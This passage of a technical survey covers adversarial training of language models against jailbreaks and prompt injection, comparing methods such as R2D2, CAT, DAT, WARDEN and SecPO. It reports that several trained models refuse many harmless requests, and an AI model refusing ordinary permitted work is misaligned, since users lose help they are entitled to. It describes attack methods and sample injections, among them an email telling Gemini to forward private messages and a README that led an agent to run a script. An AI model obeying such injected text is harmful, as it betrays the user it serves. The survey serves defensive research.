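Jia, Srikant, Mitrovska and others developed CLAWSAT, which combines contrastive learning with adversarial training. Its contrastive stage trains the model to represent a program and its adversarially altered version similarly. On summarising Python code, it improved robustness by 11% and accuracy by 6%.

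Many defences for code models attack the model only once, as offline augmentation does for text. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) trains a detector of machine-written code, attacks it on a random 10% of the training programs, and then fine-tunes it on a mixture of 70% original and 30% altered programs. The altered programs are assumed to keep their labels. But the label depends on who wrote the code, not on what it does, so after enough human edits it may be unclear whether a program still counts as machine-written.

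Fine-tuning on such examples may not protect the model from a new attack. In *XOXO* (2025), fine-tuning three code models made a new run of the attack at most about 10 percentage points less effective. *Security of Language Models for Code* also covers a comparison of five kinds of adversarial training for code, in which the min-max form's results depended on how often training generated new adversarial programs. Both findings agree with the results on text, where training with online attacks gave much better protection on long reviews than training with offline ones.

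The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes adversarial training through data augmentation as the main defence against malicious code disguised with such edits. It calls for transformation software that is scalable, varied and provably correct, and *Auto-SPT* (2025) is about automating the transformations.

Even simple edits can break a program. In Python, adding the line `if False: len = 1` to a function makes `len` a local variable throughout that function, even though the line never runs, so a later call to `len(prices)` fails. Software that inserts such lines without checking the names would produce broken programs, and the model would be trained on them with the labels of the working originals.

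## Training large language models with token search and embedding perturbations

An attacker wants a chatbot to answer a harmful request, while the developer wants it to refuse however the attacker words the request. Adversarial training for chatbots still alternates between an attack and a weight update, but both steps need a new loss because a chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels.

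### A loss with three parts

Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and the opening of a harmful answer, $\hat y$. A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of a harmful opening have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the opening has probability 0.36.

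The attack looks for the changed prompt that makes the harmful opening most likely:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\log p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x')$$

The weight update then lowers a sum of three losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x^*)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x^*)}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(v\,|\,u)}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

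The toward loss makes the refusal more likely, and the away loss makes the harmful opening less likely. The utility loss uses ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$. Without it, a model could do well on the other two losses by refusing everything.

The attacker maximises the away loss, so Danskin's theorem applies to that term if the search finds the true maximum. It doesn't apply to the toward loss, which the attacker doesn't maximise. Suppose one prompt gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.36 and the refusal 0.30, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.05. The attack picks the first prompt because it makes the harmful opening more likely, even though the toward loss is 1.2 for that prompt and 3.0 for the second. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, suggest a separate attack that makes the refusal less likely,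 but leave it for future work because it would take more computation.

The away loss also has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful opening's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6, even though the model already rarely writes that opening at 0.01. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs, beyond which a further change in the toward or away loss counts for only a thousandth as much.

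### R2D2 keeps its attacks from one update to the next

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of training with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2's away loss is $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x^*))$, which cannot fall below zero. Its attack is GCG, the gradient-guided token search that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers. GCG took about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters, which is far too slow to run from scratch at every update.

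R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on these prompts and the utility loss on ordinary conversations, then change the weights.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

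The run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running eight new attacks per update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting training. The drawback of this saving is that training returns to each prompt only about once every 22 updates on average, and five GCG steps may not make up for the changes in the weights since the last visit.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2-trained model, a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The R2D2-trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while the standard instruction-trained Mistral scored 6.5.

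Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they phrased the request as a polite question, a problem that such scores had not revealed. It did the same with a harmful request. HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Many benchmarks also leave out the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in a real conversation. Without the template, a model that refuses almost everything in a chat can still appear useful.

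### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings. Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Look up the embedding $E(v_i)$ of every token in the harmful request.
2. Add a vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding, and take ten sign-gradient steps on these vectors to make the harmful opening more likely:
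$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,E(x)+\delta)\big)$$
3. Keep the length of every $\delta_i$ within a radius $\varepsilon$, which they set to 5–10% of the average length of an embedding.
4. Compute the toward and away losses at the perturbed embeddings and the utility loss on unaltered conversations, and take one weight step.

The other method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

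$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\,|\,x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the original model, without an attack, gives the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful opening −5. Under attack, the model in training gives them −3 and −1. The refusal led by 3 and now trails by 2, so $h=-5$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, and the loss is 49. Once $h$ reaches 2, pushing it higher would raise the loss again, which helps keep the model close to the original. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would drive $h$ away from its target.)

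One CAT or CAPO update took 3.2 seconds on an A100. At that rate, a CAT run of 780 updates takes about 42 minutes and a CAPO run of 360 updates takes about 19. R2D2's 128 GPU-hours are roughly 185 times as long as the CAT run and 400 times as long as the CAPO run. Xhonneux and colleagues report a factor of 299, based on the number of passes through the model. That factor matches a comparison with CAPO's total and assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. CAT and CAPO also save memory by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

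Training on perturbed embeddings also protected models against attacks that use real text. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against Zephyr, a comparable model, trained with CAT. It still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Mistral and Phi-3. None of the main attacks succeeded against Phi-3 trained with CAPO on any of the 40 test requests, though with so few requests the true success rate for an attack could still be around 7%. Fine-tuning Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations gave no robustness, so the perturbations were essential. Using a single large attack step in training worked about as well as using ten, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

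The benefit of CAT varies a lot between models. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, reran CAT and averaged the success rates of four attacks. CAT reduced the average from 85% to 10% on Mistral, but only from 11.3% to 10.6% on Llama 2, which was already fairly robust.

### Perturbing the activations

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) applied the perturbation deeper in the network. If $g_1$ is the first part of the network and $g_2$ the rest, the inner problem becomes

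$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_2(g_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

This method is called latent adversarial training (LAT). Huang, Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on image classifiers in 2015. Casper and colleagues' attack raises the loss on the desired answer without targeting a particular harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues report that LAT in some cases made language models more likely to forget triggers planted by poisoned training data.

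The case for latent adversarial training (LAT) is strongest when the developer doesn't know which prompt sets off a bad behaviour. Changing the model's activations may set it off without that prompt, and training can then suppress it. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used LAT against harmful behaviour that persists after ordinary safety training. But many activation patterns correspond to no prompt, so LAT may train the model on states that no user can cause.

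### Why vectors that match no token might help

The ball CAT searches around a token's embedding will rarely contain another token's embedding, because two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, or at least 14 times CAT's radius. Attacks such as GCG also add tokens to the prompt, while CAT leaves the prompt's length unchanged. The usual argument for relaxations, that the continuous set contains every real input, therefore doesn't explain CAT's success.

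Xhonneux and colleagues compared several versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under the embedding attack and the loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what you would get from a correlation that high across only four models, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

Training on embedding perturbations may also protect against token attacks because both kinds of attack have to make the harmful opening more likely than the refusal. If training widens the gap between the two probabilities for inputs near a harmful request, a token attack has to shift them further. This would help less if the attacker rewords the request so thoroughly that the model no longer treats it as harmful.

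Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler model, a transformer with one linear attention layer. Its prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$, followed by a new input. An embedding matrix $W$ multiplies each $x_i$. The model must predict the new input's $y$ from the examples, without changing its weights.

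During training, the attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for adding a suffix. Fu and Wang show that

$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If they all equal 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the fraction by 17. In this model, training against larger embedding perturbations lowers the limit on the error that changes to the raw input can cause.

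The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, particular starting weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also covers training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The final constant doesn't shrink as $\varepsilon$ grows. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, a very large $\varepsilon$ shrinks every prediction towards zero when $W$ is fixed. A model that always predicts zero doesn't use its examples, so no attack on them can change its error. The theorem doesn't rule out such a model, which is the regression counterpart of a chatbot that refuses every request.

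Since both very large and very small singular values raise the bound, Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread to CAT:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested the result, ER-CAT, on six models. A language model judged usefulness by comparing each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
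|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

ER-CAT preserved much more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, but less on Llama 3.1. The adversarial loss also had a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could account for better answers. Varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect. These experiments therefore give the theory little support, though they do show that CAT can greatly reduce a model's usefulness.

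Shaopeng Fu, Liang Ding and Di Wang had used a similar theory in 2025 to study token attacks that add a suffix. Zhang and colleagues summarise the work as offering theoretical and practical evidence that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes that are quadratically longer. For example, if training on 10 tokens protected against 100, training on 20 would protect against 400. A defender could then train on short suffixes, which have far fewer combinations to search. The result concerns added suffixes, but an attacker can also reword the whole request.

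### Widening the set of prompts

MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines embedding perturbations with paraphrases of harmful requests, and one version also uses GCG. A paraphrase can move a prompt much further than a small perturbation can, so the model learns to refuse requests that CAT's perturbations would not reach. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, GCG failed against MixAT on all 40 requests but succeeded in 15–22.5% of cases against two CAT models.

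Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the main weakness is the small collection of harmful requests used for training. CAT looks for the worst vector near each request in that collection, but users can make the same request in the past tense or in another language.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the diffusion model fills in prompts that might have led to it. DAT generates 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, keeps the 16 per behaviour that work best on the model being protected, and runs CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

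They justify this with a theorem. If the loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\tau$, the average worst-case losses on the two differ by at most $2B\tau$. With $B=5$ and $\tau=0.1$, the difference is at most 1. But nobody can measure $\tau$ for all the harmful prompts people might write, and keeping the best 16 of 1,000 changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

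The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviours for Llama 3 8B. "Random edits" tries many random changes to a prompt's spelling and layout, and "Inpainting" uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last column gives the share of requests the model answers on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
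|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack, which generates its prompts by the same method as DAT's training data. Against the other attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT and MixAT. The test behaviours came from a different benchmark, so DAT didn't just memorise its training requests, but the results give little evidence of how it would handle prompts from a different source.

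Training on the diffusion prompts without embedding perturbations protected the model well against Inpainting but left it open to random edits. The quality of the prompts also mattered. At similar rates of compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of Inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

All four models adversarially trained with embedding or activation perturbations refused more than half of the XSTest requests, compared with about a third for the original model. DAT matched CAT on this measure on Llama 3. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of the best attack per behaviour was 18% with DAT, compared with 93% with CAT. However, the DAT model answered only 46.4% of harmless requests, compared with 54.4% for the CAT model and 74.8% for the model before any adversarial training.

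### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the losses over its training requests, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence if the rest are safe. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives them more weight. It minimises the highest average loss over all weightings $Q$ of the examples that stay close to equal weights $P$, with closeness measured by KL divergence:

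$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\;\Big\{\sum_i Q_i L_i-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

The attacker therefore chooses both the perturbation of each prompt and, within limits, which prompts count most. This moves training a step from Wald's average towards his minimax rule. Convex duality turns the choice of weights into a search for a single number $\lambda\ge0$, which minimises

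$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

Each example's weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 4, their weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 when $\lambda+\kappa=10$. When $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the third request's weight rises to 0.91, so the other two have little effect on the update.

WARDEN can find the best $\lambda$ for each batch or learn it gradually. The table shows the average success rate of four attacks and the share of 40 simple harmless requests answered, before and after adding WARDEN. The MixAT rows use a learned $\lambda$, and the other rows use one found for each batch.

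| Model and method | Attack success | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr, MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
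| Llama 3, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

WARDEN helps most where the original method left many successful attacks. With CAPO, however, Zephyr began to refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Learning $\lambda$ for CAT on Llama 3 stopped every attack but reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 100% to 65%. The results are also sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$. With CAPO on Mistral, fixing it at 5 gave 53.6% attack success, worse than the 44.1% without WARDEN.

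The harmless column covers only 40 requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 points and small differences mean little. It is also easy to miss many refusals when testing only with simple requests. Zhang and colleagues' CAT version of Llama 3 answered all 40, whereas Hu and colleagues' CAT version answered fewer than half of the XSTest requests, although the training runs differed.

### Models that score text

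Tests on chatbots need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tamber and colleagues studied retrievers (which find documents), rerankers (which reorder them) and reward models (which score answers). Attacks on these models can be tested without a judge, because an attack that edits text succeeds if an irrelevant document comes first or a bad answer outscores a good one.

One study compared training on token search with training on embedding perturbations, using the same models. HotFlip attacks on its reward model succeeded in 95.3% of cases after ordinary training, 92.7% after training on one-step embedding perturbations, and 68.3% after training on HotFlip swaps. The attacks needed an average of 94, 123 and 258 edits respectively, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits. Training on embedding perturbations improved ordinary performance more, raising scores from 57.0 to 58.1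 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers, much as it had for text classifiers. It did not reliably help against text inserted into a document.

Training the reward model on a combination of HotFlip swaps, simple typing errors, inserted text and embedding perturbations reduced HotFlip's success against it to 64.7%. This robustness is useful when developers use the reward model to train a chatbot, because the chatbot may learn to produce answers that score highly without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had gone through the combined training. Under the weaker of two penalties for drifting from the original chatbot, a language-model judge preferred the second version in 46.3% of comparisons and the first in 42.6%. Under the stronger penalty, it preferred the second in 46.1% and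 the first in 39.9%.

The second version also tended to drift less from the original chatbot. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on unaltered text, but the chatbot trained with it was about as good as the one trained with the medium-strength version.

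## Training large language models against attacks written by another model

A person attacking a chatbot can invent a pretext, such as posing as its administrator or describing a theft as a routine check. Another language model can also write such attacks, which token swaps and embedding perturbations cannot produce. Adversarial training can therefore use one model to write attacks and train a second model on the most effective ones.

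Much of this work aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Google's Gemini to summarise new emails. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Gemini receives the request and the email in one prompt and may follow the instructions in both. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

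### A search conducted in prose

The inner step usually works like this:

1. Take a user's request and the data that goes with it, and add an injected instruction to the data.
2. Ask the attacker model for several new wordings of the injection.
3. Run the model in training on each one.
4. Ask a judge model to score how far each response follows the injection.
5. Show the attacker the responses and scores, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
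6. Train on the injection with the highest score, using the answer to the clean request as the target.

If $u$ is the request, $d$ the data, $y$ the right answer and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ the injections that the attacker tried, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,d,y)}\big[L(\theta,(u,d\oplus a^*),y)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_n\}}J\big(a,f_\theta(u,d\oplus a)\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ adds the injection to the data, $f_\theta$ is the model's response and $J$ is the judge's score.

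This still alternates between attacks and weight updates, as Mądry and colleagues did. It also avoids the labelling problem of word substitution. The model should ignore every instruction in the data, so the right answer stays the same whatever instruction is injected.

However, as with jailbreaks, there is no explicit perturbation set. The rules fix where the attacker's text goes but don't restrict what it says, so how close the search gets to the true maximum depends on the attacker. The judge's score also differs from the training loss, so even the injection with the highest possible score may not maximize the loss, as Danskin's theorem requires.

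### The best of 240 injections

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers. Meta-SecAlign uses a fixed template to insert an unrelated instruction into the data accompanying an ordinary request, then trains the model to prefer its answer to the real request over its answer to the inserted instruction. Fixed attacks rarely succeed against the trained model, but attackers who adapt their wording usually succeed.

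Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed injections with ones found by search. For each training example, they ran eight searches of 30 rounds, or 240 attempts. The searches started from different pretexts, such as urgency or a claim of authority. One of Google's small Gemini models wrote the injections, and another scored the responses from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements to the injections. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. The injection repeats this request, then adds a "System Note" that requires an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step.

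With 19,157 examples, this comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus the calls to the Gemini models. This was feasible because the searches for a whole batch ran at the same time. Training made only one pass through the data, in about 75 weight updates, so the model was trained on a single searched attack per example.

### Changing the reference in the loss

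Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the undefended model, $\pi_0$. If $y_w$ is the good answer, $y_l$ the answer that obeys the injection, and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w|x_{\text{inj}})}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l|x_{\text{inj}})}\Big).$$

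The reference in this loss is the undefended model's behaviour under attack, which is the behaviour that training should remove. Chen and colleagues instead use its behaviour on the clean input:

$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w|x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l|x_{\text{clean}})}\Big).$$

Suppose the undefended model gives these log-probabilities:

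| Input | Good answer | Answer that obeys the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −20 | −60 |
| Injected | −50 | −25 |

Suppose the good answer's log-probability is 40 higher than the bad answer's on the clean input but 25 lower under attack, and training reduces the gap under attack to 5. DPO's loss uses the improvement of 20, so with $\beta=0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ is 2 and the loss is only 0.13, although the model is still about 150 times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one under attack. SecPO's loss uses the difference between −5 and the clean value of 40, so the number inside $\sigma$ is −4.5 and the loss is 4.51.

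For any one example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in size. In this case SecPO's gradient is about eight times as large. The ratio depends on how far the injection shifted the undefended model's preference, so SecPO emphasizes the examples where injections work.

Chen and colleagues justify the loss with a hypothetical oracle that responds to an injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. They prove that minimising SecPO is equivalent to maximising a reward while staying close to this oracle. The proof assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and random preference labels that follow a particular formula. They acknowledge that their fixed labels may not meet that last condition. Because the good answer is always the preferred one in their data, both losses keep falling as the model favours it more strongly, and neither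 has a minimum at its reference. The heavier weighting of vulnerable examples is therefore a safer explanation of SecPO's results than closeness to an oracle.

### How much each change helped

Chen and colleagues tested the models on SEP, a collection of tasks whose data contain an unrelated instruction. Two of the attacks, called Genetic and TAP, use language models to search through up to 800 injections per task. The third, PISmith, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks, and then tries ten injections. The table gives attack success rates:

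| Model | Training attacks | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Fixed | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Searched for Llama | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Searched for Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

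Adversarial training cut the success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. There are no results for the SecPO loss with fixed training attacks under these three tests, so the table doesn't show how much the loss would achieve alone. Average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, from 88.9% for the undefended Qwen model to 89.1% for the SecPO version.

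The best-known result comes from AgentDojo, a test in which models use tools such as email and calendars. With up to 800 attempts per case, the Genetic attack succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%) against the SecPO version of Qwen and 63 of 80 (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign. It succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended model, so Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection. The improvement is more impressive because the training examples contained no tool use.

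Chen and colleagues added injections saved from the Llama run to Qwen's training data instead of putting Qwen through the min-max loop. This is offline augmentation with attacks on a different model, and training took 56 GPU-hours. For classifiers of long film reviews, training on offline attacks had worked much less well than training on online ones. A pretext that fools one chatbot may transfer to another better than a word swap that exploits one classifier's quirks, but nobody has trained Qwen both ways to compare. In SecOPD, a different training method, replacing the fixed attacks with the saved injections and changing nothing else reduced the Genetic attack's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

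All three attacks in the table use language models to write text, as the training attack did. When the training attacks were found by search, the SecPO loss also did better than DPO against the token search GCG, which succeeded in 5.8% of cases with SecPO and 8.7% with DPO. SecPO did slightly worse against an attack that imitates the markers between messages, which succeeded in 10.6% of cases with SecPO and 9.7% with DPO.

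The attacks that still work tend to look like part of the user's task. In a larger collection of 1,838 agent tasks, 140 injections succeeded against the SecPO version of Qwen, and in 75 of these cases the model also completed the user's task. In one, the user asked for a repair to a Python installation. A project's README file listed an unrelated script with weak cryptography as "required for tests to pass", and the model wrote and ran it. An attacker can also plant a false bug report that leads the agent to download a harmful package. Such a report contains no instruction, so the attack can work even on a model that ignores every instruction in the data.

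### A negative result for embedding perturbations

Chen and colleagues also tried gradient steps on embeddings as a faster inner step. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and updated them to make the bad answer more likely. They tested six set-ups, combining three placements of the vectors with two numbers of gradient steps, all with Llama 3.1 8B and the DPO loss. After this training, fixed attacks on SEP succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. One of the two set-ups that reached 2.2% scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text attacks.

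The loss of ability is a serious problem, but the attack success rates are weak evidence against the method because the test used fixed templates, the kind of attack the baseline had trained on. The model trained with searched text and DPO also did worse than the baseline on this test, with an attack success rate of 2.3%, although its training had cut the Genetic attack's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. The set-ups also differ from CAT, which perturbs only the prompt's own tokens.

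### Earlier work at Google and OpenAI

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues reported partial success with adversarial training against prompt injection in Gemini 2.5. Chen and colleagues' claim that nobody in the literature had reported success is therefore too broad. Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to find working injections and a fourth to turn these into many thousands of varied examples. To get target responses, they ran the model with an added warning and kept the answers in which it ignored the injection. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the examples paired with these responses and trained it further by reinforcement learning.

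They measured how often new attacks could extract a passport number:

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic (one model writes, another criticises) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

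The average fell by 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, which the adversarial training data did not include. The two versions of Gemini also differ in many other ways, so adversarial training may not account for the whole change.

OpenAI's first public account, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the company's browser agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning and actions before choosing its final version. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users, so a developer was using the method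 before SecPO. OpenAI published no success rates, which makes it harder to assess how well the method worked.

In July 2026, three months before SecPO, OpenAI published *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, which had trained on its attacks. Chen and colleagues cite this work but set it aside as proprietary, and their claim is more plausible for open methods. They note that ARLAS, an earlier method with a reinforcement-learning attacker, improved security by only about 1%, and they describe another method, CoER, as concurrent with their own.

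### Attackers that learn alongside the defender

SecPO's attacker improves its injections within a search, but its weights stay fixed during training. Self-play trains the attacker as well as the defender. Wallace and colleagues train an attacker, GPT-Red, that edits one tool result or a few files that the defender will read. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red gets no reward if automatic checks find that it edited something a real attacker couldn't reach. In smaller experiments, defenders became robust faster and ended up more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against one with frozen weights.

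GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Few other groups could obtain that much, so Chen and colleagues chose a search.

The result for GPT-5.6 calls for some caution because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. Human-written attacks from a 2025 competition all failed against GPT-5.6, but their writers were targeting older models. In tests with other attacks and tasks kept out of training, many of them chosen for difficulty, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

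### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Some researchers justify self-play with game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to jailbreaks. A reward model rates each prompt $y_A$ and response $y_D$ from −1 to 1, and the two sides want opposite things:

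$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

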